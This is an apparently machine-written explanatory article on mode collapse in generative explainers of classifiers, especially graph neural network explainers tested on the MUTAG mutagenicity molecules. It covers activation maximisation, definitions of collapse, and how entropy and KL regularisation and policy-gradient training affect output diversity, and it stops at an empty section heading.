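# Mode collapse in generative explanation methods

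## How a classifier is explained by generating inputs

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph or a molecule to one class from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a set of examples, but reading those weights reveals almost nothing about which features lead it to choose a class. Generative explanation methods, or explainers, instead search for inputs that the trained classifier scores highly for a class, or train a second model to produce them, and a person then examines the results. An explainer can fail by repeatedly returning the same few structures, or trivial ones, while missing many others that the classifier responds to. This failure is called mode collapse, a term from research on generative models.

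### Class scores

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. Write $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on input $x$. Logits can take any value, so most classifiers pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the choice matters when a method increases the score. If classes A and B have logits of 2 and 0, A has a probability of 0.88. Raising A's logit to 7 increases that probability to 0.999, but so does keeping A's logit at 2 and lowering B's to −5. An input can therefore make the classifier nearly certain of A by containing less evidence for B, with no more evidence for A. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also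 tried maximising the probability, but the images were less striking.

An image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit will probably also activate the "impala" output, because the animals look alike. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) therefore prefer the softmax probability, or its logarithm, to the logit for showing what is particular to one class. Later explainers use both logits and softmax probabilities.

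### One prediction or a whole class

Simonyan and colleagues produced two kinds of explanation from the same network. For a given photograph, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and a map of these values tends to highlight the object in the picture. Such a map is an instance-level explanation because it accounts for one prediction. They also produced a model-level explanation by constructing an artificial image that scores highly for a class as a whole and doesn't depend on any particular photograph.

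According to *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020), a person using instance-level explanations may have to go through a great many examples before trusting the model. Model-level explanations take less labour but are less precise. The saving in labour depends on a few generated inputs representing everything the classifier associates with the class, which they cannot do under mode collapse.

### Activation maximisation

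The basic technique comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who named it activation maximisation. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the input, looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ penalises inputs that the user does not want and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from some $x_0$, often random noise. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradient, the direction in input space in which the objective rises fastest, and the input takes a small step that way:

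$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\big(\nabla f_c(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t)\big)$$

The steps continue until the score stops increasing or passes a chosen threshold. They reach a local maximum, where the score is higher than at nearby inputs but not necessarily the highest possible.

The input needs some limit. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, doubling every pixel value would double a positive score, and no maximum would exist. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the images in the dataset. Simonyan and colleagues instead penalized the squared norm of the image. Their network was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result.

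The penalty also helps keep the search near images a person can read. Nguyen and colleagues show an image generated without one, which looks like coloured noise but which the network classifies as a bell pepper. Researchers have since tried penalising roughness and extreme pixel values, and blurring or jittering the image between steps, for the same reason. A penalty that favours resemblance to real data acts as a realism term. Each image therefore depends on both the classifier and $R$, and either could be the reason a feature is missing from it.

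If a score has several peaks, different starting points could lead to different answers. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit and mostly got the same pattern. This surprised them, since the response of a unit deep in a network is a complicated function of its input. They found the result encouraging, because if one pattern dominates, displaying it characterises the unit well. However, they tested hidden units in the third layer of networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, which are quite different from a class like "bell pepper", and even more so from "mutagenic". For units that produce several patterns, they suggested averaging the patterns, keeping the strongest, or displaying them all, though only the last option preserves the variety.

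### One input per run, or many from a generator

Activation maximisation produces one input per run. Nguyen and colleagues describe a refinement that searches over a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers instead of over pixels. A separate, already trained network $G$ converts the code into an image, so the objective becomes $f_c(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)$. The images look far more natural, because $G$ can produce little else, but each run still gives only one. A user who wants ten different images has to run the search ten times, with no guarantee that the results will differ.

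The other design learns a whole distribution of inputs, $p_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that samples from it score well on average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[f_c(x)\big] - \lambda R(\theta)$$

After training, drawing more samples takes almost no compute. In *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023) survey explainers that similarly learn a distribution, many of them for individual predictions. They credit these explainers with being fast and able to handle inputs that were not in the training data. How much a thousand more samples add to the first one depends on how widely $p_\theta$ spreads.

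A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an input, so that different random numbers can give different images or molecules. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. A mode is one of the distinct kinds of input that are likely under a distribution. Handwritten digits have at least ten modes, and a generator that produces only convincing zeros can pass the discriminator every time while missing the other nine digits. In an explainer, the training signal comes from the fixed classifier, sometimes together with a discriminator, and the modes of interest are the distinct kinds of input that the classifier scores highly for the class being explained.

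### Graphs and graph neural networks

Much of the research on generative explainers concerns graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges; in a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. A computer can store a graph of $N$ nodes as two tables. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. For an atom, this row is all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the element. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has $a_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise.

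A graph neural network (GNN) classifies such an object by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the features of its neighbours, combines them with its own and puts the result through a trained transformation. In the networks that Yuan and colleagues explain, one layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = \sigma\big(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}X_l W_l\big)$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with every node also joined to itself, $D$ records how many edges each node has and keeps the sums in proportion, $W_l$ holds the trained weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Their classifier for molecules has three of these layers, so each atom's final row reflects atoms up to three bonds away. The network then averages the rows into a single vector for the molecule, and two ordinary layers turn that vector into the class scores. (An average keeps proportions and loses totals. A classifier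 built this way gives a graph and two unconnected copies of that graph exactly the same score.)

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, which a graph's discrete edges don't allow. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image, but a bond either exists or doesn't. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, therefore treat the gradient with respect to a discrete adjacency matrix as non-existent. The search could use fractional entries, but they would have to be rounded at the end, and the classifier may score the rounded graph quite differently. Trying every graph is infeasible because 18 nodes allow $2^{153}$ arrangements of edges, about $10^{46}$, even before counting the possible choices of atoms.

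Yuan and colleagues identify two further obstacles. A viewer may still recognize a pepper in a blurry image but cannot make sense of a blurry graph. Chemical rules, such as the maximum number of bonds an atom can form, are also not differentiable, so they cannot be included directly in the gradient. XGNN avoids all these obstacles by using rewards to train a generator that adds one edge at a time, and GNNInterpreter avoids them by learning a probability for each possible edge.

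### The MUTAG molecules

Both of these explainers were tested on MUTAG, a small collection of molecules that makes a convenient running example. The data come from a 1991 paper by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. They gathered published results of the Ames test, which uses *Salmonella* bacteria to test whether a chemical causes mutations, and modelled 188 compounds. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, 125 of these have high mutagenic activity and 63 have little or none, so a classifier that labelled every compound mutagenic would be right about two-thirds of the time.

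The survey gives an average of 26 atoms and 27.9 bonds per molecule, while Yuan and colleagues give 17.93 and 19.79. Leaving out the hydrogens would produce this gap of about eight atoms and eight bonds, and the seven atom types that Yuan and colleagues list (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, iodine, chlorine and bromine) do not include hydrogen.

Debnath and colleagues studied only nitro compounds, so the presence of the nitro group (NO2) cannot by itself separate the classes in MUTAG, although the textbook account is that NO2 makes a molecule mutagenic. Wang and Shen say more accurately that mutagenic molecules tend to have *more* NO2 groups, and that carbon rings occur in both classes. Yuan and colleagues instead count carbon rings, along with NO2, as mutagenic. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the number of rings is what matters, and *D4Explainer* (2023) reports that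 molecules with three or more fused rings are more likely to be mutagenic than those with one or two. A classifier could therefore use more than one kind of evidence even in this small dataset.

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) distinguishes MUTAG from a larger dataset, Mutagenicity, and notes that the larger one has a much greater variety of toxic groups. Papers don't use these names consistently, though, and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses "Mutag" for a set of 4,337 molecules. For the larger dataset, *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites a list of 39 structural motifs that chemists have linked to mutagenicity, of which NO2 is the most often quoted. Other groups, such as CF3 and SO3H, are evidence against mutagenicity, so the non-mutagenic class also has patterns of its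 own.

We can't tell what a classifier has learned from a chemist's list of the causes of mutagenicity. Earlier work on the 4,337 molecules took both NO2 and the amino group NH2 to be the true causes. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* argues that NH2 has very little influence on the labels, because it needs activation by enzymes to reach its full effect and the data come from tests without such activation. A network trained on those labels could therefore correctly ignore NH2. It could also have learned a chance correlation in the sample that no chemist would accept as a cause.

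Yuan and colleagues consider a user who predicts the effects of drugs with a GNN and wants to compare its rules with those of chemistry. A generated molecule full of NO2 groups confirms one rule, but it doesn't show whether fused rings, amines or something absurd also count as evidence for the class, and nine more molecules of the same sort wouldn't either. The user needs the range of things that the classifier uses as evidence, including those nobody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues' definition partly meets this need. They define a model-level explanation of a graph classifier as a distinctive pattern that is common among the graphs the network assigns to a class, and that the network also assigns to that class when the pattern is the only input. Maximising the class score addresses the second condition, but the score alone can't establish whether the pattern is common or whether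 there are others.

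## What counts as mode collapse in an explainer

Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, observe that the literature on GANs has no agreed definition of mode collapse, and they propose one. Let $P$ be the target distribution, which the generator should imitate, and $Q$ the distribution it actually produces. The pair shows $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-mode collapse, for some $\varepsilon < \delta$, if there is a set of inputs $S$ with

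$$P(S) \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad Q(S) \le \varepsilon$$

In other words, some set of inputs makes up at least $\delta$ of the target but at most $\varepsilon$ of the output. Suppose the target is the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. One generator produces only numbers above 0.2, so it misses a fifth of the target completely ($\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta = 0.2$). Another covers the whole range but produces too few numbers below 0.5, with a density of 0.6 there and 1.4 above. Any set that makes up a fifth of the target still makes up at least 0.12 of this generator's output. Both generators are 0.2 from the target in total variation distance, a standard measure, but only the first leaves out part of the range entirely.

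The definition requires a target distribution $P$. For a GAN, the training data supply $P$. An explainer has a classifier, which scores any input but doesn't determine how often each kind of input should appear. There is also no standard test. *GIN-Graph* (2025), which presents a GAN-based explainer for graphs, leaves a universal metric for explanation graphs to future work because the datasets are so diverse.

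### Three possible targets

One candidate for the target is every input that scores above some threshold, $\{x : f_c(x) \ge \tau\}$. This set depends only on the classifier and $\tau$, and it is the closest match to what activation maximisation searches. But it could be full of inputs that nobody would ever submit to the classifier, and an explainer that covered the set evenly might return mostly those. Wang and Shen warn that a local maximum can lie outside the training distribution, where it is mathematically legitimate but may reveal nothing about how the model handles real data.

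The real inputs of the class are a more natural choice. Since the aim is to explain the classifier, these should be the inputs it assigns to the class, correctly or not, as in the definition by Chen and colleagues. Real inputs come with frequencies, so $P$ is easy to estimate. However, they leave out patterns that the classifier would respond to but that don't occur in the dataset, and they vary in many ways that the classifier ignores.

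A third target is the set of distinct features that the classifier uses. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022) criticises XGNN because nothing guarantees that each graph it generates corresponds to a separate unit of decision making. Nobody has a list of these features, and even counting them is hard. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues searched a GNN's hidden layers for "activation rules", combinations of hidden values that tend to be active together in graphs assigned to one class. They then looked for the subgraph that best characterised each rule. On the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, several rules led to the same subgraph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues leave open whether the network holds redundant copies of one feature or the subgraphs are too crude to show a real difference between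 the rules.

An invented example shows how much the three targets can differ. Suppose a classifier labels a molecule mutagenic if it contains an NO2 group, three fused rings or a chain of four iodine atoms. The iodine rule is an accident of training, and no molecule in the dataset triggers it. Of the real molecules in the class, 70% contain NO2 and the other 30% contain three fused rings.

| What the explainer returns | Against all inputs above the threshold | Against the real inputs | Against the features in use |
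|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic molecules, 70% with NO2 and 30% with fused rings | Collapsed: no iodine chains and no unrealistic graphs | Not collapsed | One feature of three is missing |
| Three small graphs, each showing one motif alone | Collapsed: three graphs out of a vast number | Collapsed: no complete molecules | Not collapsed |
| A random sample of all graphs above the threshold | Not collapsed | Collapsed: realistic molecules hardly ever appear | Not collapsed, though a person may never spot the motifs |

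An explainer should cover the features the classifier uses, because the user wants to know what the classifier responds to. With these features as the target, an explainer has collapsed for a class if its outputs, pooled over as many samples or runs as practical, show only a few of the distinct patterns that lead the classifier to that class. In practice, real inputs can stand in for the full set of patterns. They also provide weights for the patterns, so missing one that accounts for 30% of the classifier's decisions matters more than missing one that accounts for 0.1%. An explainer may count as collapsed under one target but not another, so a claim of collapse means little unless the target is specified.

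### Failures that resemble collapse

Mode collapse is a lack of variety across a set of generated inputs, whereas repetition can occur within a single input. A molecule with five NO2 groups is repetitive, but the next molecule may have five fused rings, and the set as a whole may be varied. Ten nearly identical molecules with one NO2 group each show mode collapse, even though no single molecule is repetitive.

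A degenerate output scores highly but has no informative structure. In the comparison reported in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, XGNN never produced more than a single node for a class named "action". A single node is degenerate no matter how often the explainer returns it, and a set of varied but meaningless tangles of edges could pass a diversity test and be just as useless.

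Memorisation can occur with full coverage, because a generator that copies its training molecules may reproduce every pattern in the class. *MAGE* (2024), which describes an explainer that builds molecules out of motifs, checks for copying with a novelty score, the percentage of generated graphs that do not overlap with the training set. The score was 100% for both classes on all six datasets. This is good evidence against memorisation but not against collapse, since one new molecule generated a thousand times would also score 100%.

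Instability is variation between runs of the explainer. If one run returns only NO2 molecules and the next only fused rings, each run has collapsed, but the two together cover both patterns. An explainer that returns only NO2 molecules every time is perfectly stable, yet it misses the fused rings. Erhan and colleagues mostly got a single pattern from nine random starts, which may mean that the unit responds to only one pattern or that the search reaches only one of several.

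Lin and colleagues also distinguish lost modes from another phenomenon called mode collapse, in which a generator turns two very different codes into the same picture of a lizard. They exclude it from their definition because such a generator might still produce every other animal in the right proportions. Model collapse is even less closely related, despite its name. It is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models, in which rare cases tend to disappear first. Mode collapse can occur in an explainer trained without any generated data.

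### Hard cases for the definition

Low diversity is a symptom of mode collapse only if the class has more than one pattern, and some classes have just one. BA2, a synthetic dataset that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use, contains 1,000 graphs with an average of 25 nodes. Half of them contain a ring of five nodes, and the other half contain a "house", a square with a triangular roof. An explainer that returns a house a hundred times for the house class is correct, and more variety would only add noise. Comparing those hundred houses with whole real graphs would wrongly suggest collapse, because the rest of each real graph is random.

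The dataset's designer can't guarantee that the classifier learned the intended pattern, either. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that a model sometimes picks up a different cue that separates the classes just as well. For example, a house is a five-node ring with one extra edge that creates a triangle. If the random part of the graphs contains no triangles, a classifier could detect the triangle and assign everything else to the ring class.

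A default class of this kind has no pattern of its own. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, analyse a simple formal version, in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least one motif from a fixed list and to class 0 otherwise. Class 0 has no features for an explainer to miss, so the term "mode collapse" doesn't apply. The accurate explanation is "none of those motifs", which a generated graph can't express on its own. A search would still return something, perhaps a blank image or a single node. Ten varied graphs would mislead a reader more than ten single nodes, because the reader would look for ten patterns. Wang and Shen call this situation the bias attribution issue and claim that model-level explainers can diagnose it, whereas explanations of single predictions fail on it.

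The most important case in practice is a class with two sufficient motifs, A and B, that give softmax probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. A search that works perfectly returns A every time. With a threshold of 0.98, A is the only mode and nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, B is also a mode and the explainer has missed it, although the classifier's decision is the same in either case. Suppose that 90% of the real molecules in the class contain only B. The explainer has then missed 90% of the class because A scores 0.02 higher, which is $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.9$ in the notation of Lin and colleagues. This is collapse by the feature-based definition, even though the search worked correctly.

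Explanations of single predictions can produce the same result even when each one is correct. Huang and colleagues show that, in their formal model, the best explanation of a class 1 graph is any one of the motifs it contains. The proof, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), constructs an explainer that always reports whichever of these motifs comes first on a list. If every molecule in a set contains both A and B, and A is listed first, the explainer never reports B. That version also introduces a "motif coverage rate" and tests it on synthetic graphs with two motifs per class. The rate for a graph counts only the motif that the explainer covers best, so when a graph contains both motifs, an explainer gets a full score for finding either.

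### Can one maximising input explain a class?

Developers of explainers seldom set out why an input with the highest score should explain a class. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The class score measures how much evidence for the class an input contains.
2. The input with the highest score therefore contains the strongest evidence.
3. The same evidence leads the classifier to assign ordinary inputs to the class.
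4. No other kind of evidence does so, or not often enough to matter.

If all four hold, that one input explains the class.

The logit measures evidence for one class alone, whereas the softmax probability also depends on the other classes' logits. The highest-scoring input found shows the strongest evidence for the class only if the search reached the global maximum. Even then, that input may just contain a lot of ordinary evidence.

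Experiments are needed to tell whether the same evidence decides ordinary cases, and XGNN did poorly in one test. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used it to generate 20 graphs per class for the Mutagenicity dataset, each with at most six nodes. Only one of the 40 occurred inside any molecule in the dataset. For the others, the largest fragment shared with a real molecule made up 60% of the generated graph on average. The one realistic graph was a carbon atom bonded to two carbons and a hydrogen, a fragment so common that the researchers doubt it has anything to do with mutagenicity. The test covered only one explainer on one classifier, with very small graphs. It shows that the graphs were unrealistic, but not how many patterns the class has.

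The most direct objection is to the premise that there is no other kind of evidence. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues argue that a model's decision for a class "cannot be summarized into a single prototype", since several different phenomena can lead to the same class. Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, likewise call it a strong and unrealistic assumption that a single graph can explain each class. Chemistry supports this objection, and the classifier's behaviour does too, to some extent. The subgraphs that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues recovered from the classifier's activation rules include part of an aromatic amine, a nitro group and a six-carbon piece of a larger ring system, all of which chemists associate with toxicity. A decision tree that used only the number of atoms matching each rule reproduced 87% of the classifier's decisions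 on test molecules, so the rules account for most but not all of its behaviour.

The objection is slightly unfair to XGNN's procedure, which will generate as many graphs as the user requests. The assumption comes from XGNN's objective, a class score that does not reward finding a second pattern once the first scores well.

The best reply is that a prototype is only a summary. An average income describes a country without implying that everyone earns it, and a generated molecule could likewise represent a class without covering everything in it. Kamal and colleagues themselves use such a summary to interpret an activation rule. From all the graphs that trigger the rule, they pick the median graph, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. They then search within it for the subgraph that best matches the rule.

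A maximum, however, lies at the edge of a set, unlike a median. Describing a class by its highest-scoring input is like describing a town's population by its tallest resident, which works only if everyone is about the same height. In the example with motifs A and B, the median molecule would probably contain B, while the maximum contains A. The reply also works only for those who claim no more than a summary. Wang and Shen make a modest claim when they write that GNNInterpreter finds the most discriminative pattern, but they also write that a model-level method can directly explain the model's high-level decision rule. A user who wants to check that rule for mistakes needs the patterns that a summary leaves out.

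### When the best solution is itself trivial

A search may return a poor explanation because it got stuck at a bad local maximum, in which case a better optimiser would help. Or the objective's best solution may itself be uninformative. Huang and colleagues prove that this second problem can occur for a family of explainers that explain single predictions, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to model-level explanation.

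These explainers take a graph $G$ with label $Y$ and look for a small explanation $G'$ that minimises

$$I(G, G') + \alpha H(Y \mid G')$$

The mutual information $I(G, G')$ measures how much information the explanation contains about the graph, and keeping it low removes irrelevant detail. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid G')$ measures how uncertain the label remains given only the explanation. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets the balance between these two terms, and a separate constraint limits the expected number of edges. This approach is called the graph information bottleneck.

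Suppose the label depends on the graph only through some function $h(G)$, as it does whenever each graph has exactly one correct label. Take any optimal explanation $G^*$. Replace it with a graph $G'$ drawn at random by someone who knows only $h(G)$, in the same proportions in which $G^*$ occurs for that value. The new explanation predicts the label exactly as well as the old one, because nothing about $G$ except $h(G)$ affects the label. It also reveals no more about the graph:

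$$I(G, G') \le I(h(G), G') = I(h(G), G^*) \le I(G, G^*)$$

So $G'$ is also optimal, although it contains no information about the molecule beyond its class. If each graph has one correct label and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, an explainer can reach the optimum by returning the same arbitrary edge for every mutagenic molecule and a second arbitrary edge for all the others. This is total collapse within each class, and a perfect search could produce it.

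The theorem shows that a trivial optimum exists, but other optima may be informative. The proof also relies on drawing $G'$ at random without requiring it to be part of $G$. The formula permits this, but practical explainers often do not, and Huang and colleagues themselves describe the task as finding a subgraph of the input. The same proof would not work if $G'$ had to be a subgraph of $G$.

Their remedy is to replace $H(Y \mid G')$ with the cross-entropy between the label and the classifier's own prediction for $G'$. An arbitrary edge then scores well only if the classifier assigns it to the right class. Two widely used explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, already worked this way, but their developers had justified it as an approximation that takes less computation. Activation maximisation has the same protection because it also runs every candidate through the classifier. This protection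 doesn't rule out a near-complete graph or a single node that the classifier scores highly. If such an input has the highest score of all, it is the correct solution to the problem the explainer was built to solve.

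## Why maximising a class score narrows the output

Six separate mechanisms tend to make explainers that maximise a class score produce few distinct outputs. They arise in the objective, the training, the search, the generator and the classifier, so removing one often leaves the others in place. For example, even a perfect search can return an uninformative input, and a generator can be perfectly trained yet return the same informative input every time.

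### The best average needs only one input

An explainer that learns a distribution $q$ over inputs maximises the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f_c(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\, f_c(x)$$

The average score is linear in $q$ because each input contributes its score times its probability. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so putting all the probability on one top-scoring input is always optimal. For example, if three inputs have logits of 10, 9.5 and 6, always returning the first gives an average of 10, while alternating between the first two gives 9.75. The objective has no term that rewards variety, so nothing offsets the loss of 0.25.

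If the first two inputs both score 10, every split between them averages 10, so the objective favours no particular split. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the same for language models trained with a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gives one correct answer earns the same average reward as a model that gives all the correct answers equally often. Replacing the logit with a pass-or-fail score would therefore remove the advantage of the strongest motif, but an explainer would score no higher for showing a second one.

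Adding a term that makes an input less valuable as it becomes more common removes this cause, because such a term depends on the distribution as a whole. A realism penalty on each input doesn't remove it, because the average of $f_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is still linear in $q$, and a better optimiser only reaches the single input sooner.

### What an entropy bonus or a prior changes

Entropy is the obvious candidate for such a term. $H(q) = -\sum_x q(x) \log q(x)$ is zero when one input has all the probability and largest when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose the explainer maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[f_c(x)] + \tau H(q)$, where $\tau$ now stands for the weight of the bonus and no longer for a threshold. To find the optimum, add a multiplier $\nu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero:

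$$f_c(x) - \tau\big(\log q(x) + 1\big) + \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q(x) \propto \exp\big(f_c(x)/\tau\big)$$

A common alternative penalises distance from a prior $p_0$, which might be a generator trained on real molecules. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same steps for this penalty and arrives at

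$$q^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\exp\big(f_c(x)/\tau\big)$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective equals a constant minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $q$ to $q^*$. This divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so $q^*$ is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the entropy bonus is the special case of a uniform prior.

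For the three inputs above, the optimal probabilities are:

| Objective | Logit 10 | Logit 9.5 | Logit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, $\tau = 1$ | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.011 |
| Entropy bonus, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| KL penalty, prior 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, $\tau = 1$ | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| KL penalty, same prior, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

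So the bonus does remove the first cause, but how much variety it buys depends heavily on $\tau$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this to the exponential, which turns a fixed gap in score into a ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)}\exp\left(\frac{f_c(x_1) - f_c(x_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

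If two inputs have the same score, the exponential factor in their probability ratio is 1, so the ratio stays at its prior value for any $\tau$. A motif that is 99 times rarer in the prior than another with the same score stays 99 times rarer. Whether that counts as collapse in an explainer depends on the target. The proportions match those of real inputs, but a user who looks at ten samples has about a 90% chance of not seeing the rare motif.

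*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as proof that regularisation prevents mode collapse, since every input that the prior allows keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be negligible. In the third row of the table, the input with logit 6 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

Raising $\tau$ mostly adds junk, because the entropy bonus applies to all inputs and most inputs are junk. Suppose that, of the roughly $10^{46}$ possible graphs on 18 nodes, one has a logit of 10, another has 9.5, and the rest have 0. At $\tau = 1$, the best graph has a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the junk graphs have a combined weight of about $10^{46}$, so the explainer would return almost only junk. The best graph outweighs the junk only when $\tau$ is below about 0.094, where the runner-up is at least about 200 times less likely than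 the best graph. Real motifs occur in many graphs, which eases the problem, but no value of $\tau$ is guaranteed to exclude the junk and keep the runner-up. A prior fitted to real data can exclude the junk by itself, which is a strong argument for the KL version.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters here too. If the only other class has a logit of 0, the three inputs have softmax probabilities of 0.99995, 0.99993 and 0.998. The first two are now almost tied, and an entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.001$ would return them 49% and 47% of the time. A pass mark combined with a small bonus goes further and treats everything above the mark alike. Lochab and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the optimum spreads evenly over the correct answers and never gives a wrong one. (Strictly, the exponential formula leaves wrong answers a little probability, so "never" should be "hardly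 ever".)

### Early luck in training

A generator has to learn from samples because it can't average over $10^{46}$ graphs. Yuan and colleagues train XGNN's generator by policy gradient. This method usually draws a batch of outputs, scores each one and subtracts a baseline, often the average score. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

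Outputs that are already common turn up in more batches and so receive more updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a generator that picks one outcome from a list, with probabilities $p_i$ given by a softmax over adjustable numbers. If it follows the exact gradient, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

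where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Suppose motifs A and B both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and the generator starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.5. But A's term is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, and A pulls ahead. Solving the equation from this start, A has 82% and B 17% by the time everything else is down to 1%. When everything else is down to 0.1%, A has 93% and B 7%. The calculation contains no sampling noise at all, and A wins only because it began slightly ahead.

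Training can also collapse onto one motif when two start with equal probability, because a finite batch will usually contain more of one than of the other. Lochab and colleagues ran a small simulation with three correct outputs that were equally likely at the start, and training still settled on an arbitrary one. They add that an outcome becomes hard to recover once it is rare. A motif with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of batches of 16 graphs, and in the other batches its probability can fall as those of other motifs rise.

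Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or entropy regularisation. If A and B are the only outcomes left, both have an advantage of zero and the equation predicts no drift. Movement then has to come from noise, for example because the baseline is slightly too low and every sample reinforces itself. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models this noise with equations from population genetics, in which random fluctuation alone can eventually leave only one or a few variants. An entropy bonus also changes the objective, so that the optimum is the exponential distribution above, in which no ratio is infinite. In practice the bonus may still be too weak. When Sinha and colleagues tested standard training with an entropy bonus on a grid with four equally good regions, it put most of the probability on one region.

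The choice of baseline can affect which action a learner settles on. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a learner to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with a baseline of −1. Every action then has a positive advantage, so the learner reinforces whichever one it tries. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after rare actions. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that ended on the worthless action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because both possible updates then favour the better action. Plain policy gradient with a softmax is less prone to the problem, and *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that it cannot keep sampling an inferior action forever. However, these results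 only protect the best action against worse ones, so they don't ensure that the learner keeps producing B when A and B are equally good.

Larger batches reduce the noise but not the drift, and a lower learning rate only slows both. Dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, as Sinha and colleagues propose, removes the drift. Training can then converge to probabilities proportional to the rewards, which would be 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24 for rewards of 10, 9.5 and 6. Sinha and colleagues estimate the probability of an outcome from its frequency in the batch. For molecules, this requires deciding which graphs count as the same outcome, because otherwise nearly every graph in a batch could be unique and the correction would have no effect.

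*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a LessWrong post, proposes another change, comparing each reward with the value already predicted for that action. In a simple two-action case, the updates stop once the probabilities follow a softmax of the rewards, which is the same distribution that an entropy bonus with $\tau = 1$ produces. A small network trained this way on a repeated prisoner's dilemma didn't collapse, but its behaviour varied between trials and may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

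### Restarts that end in the same place

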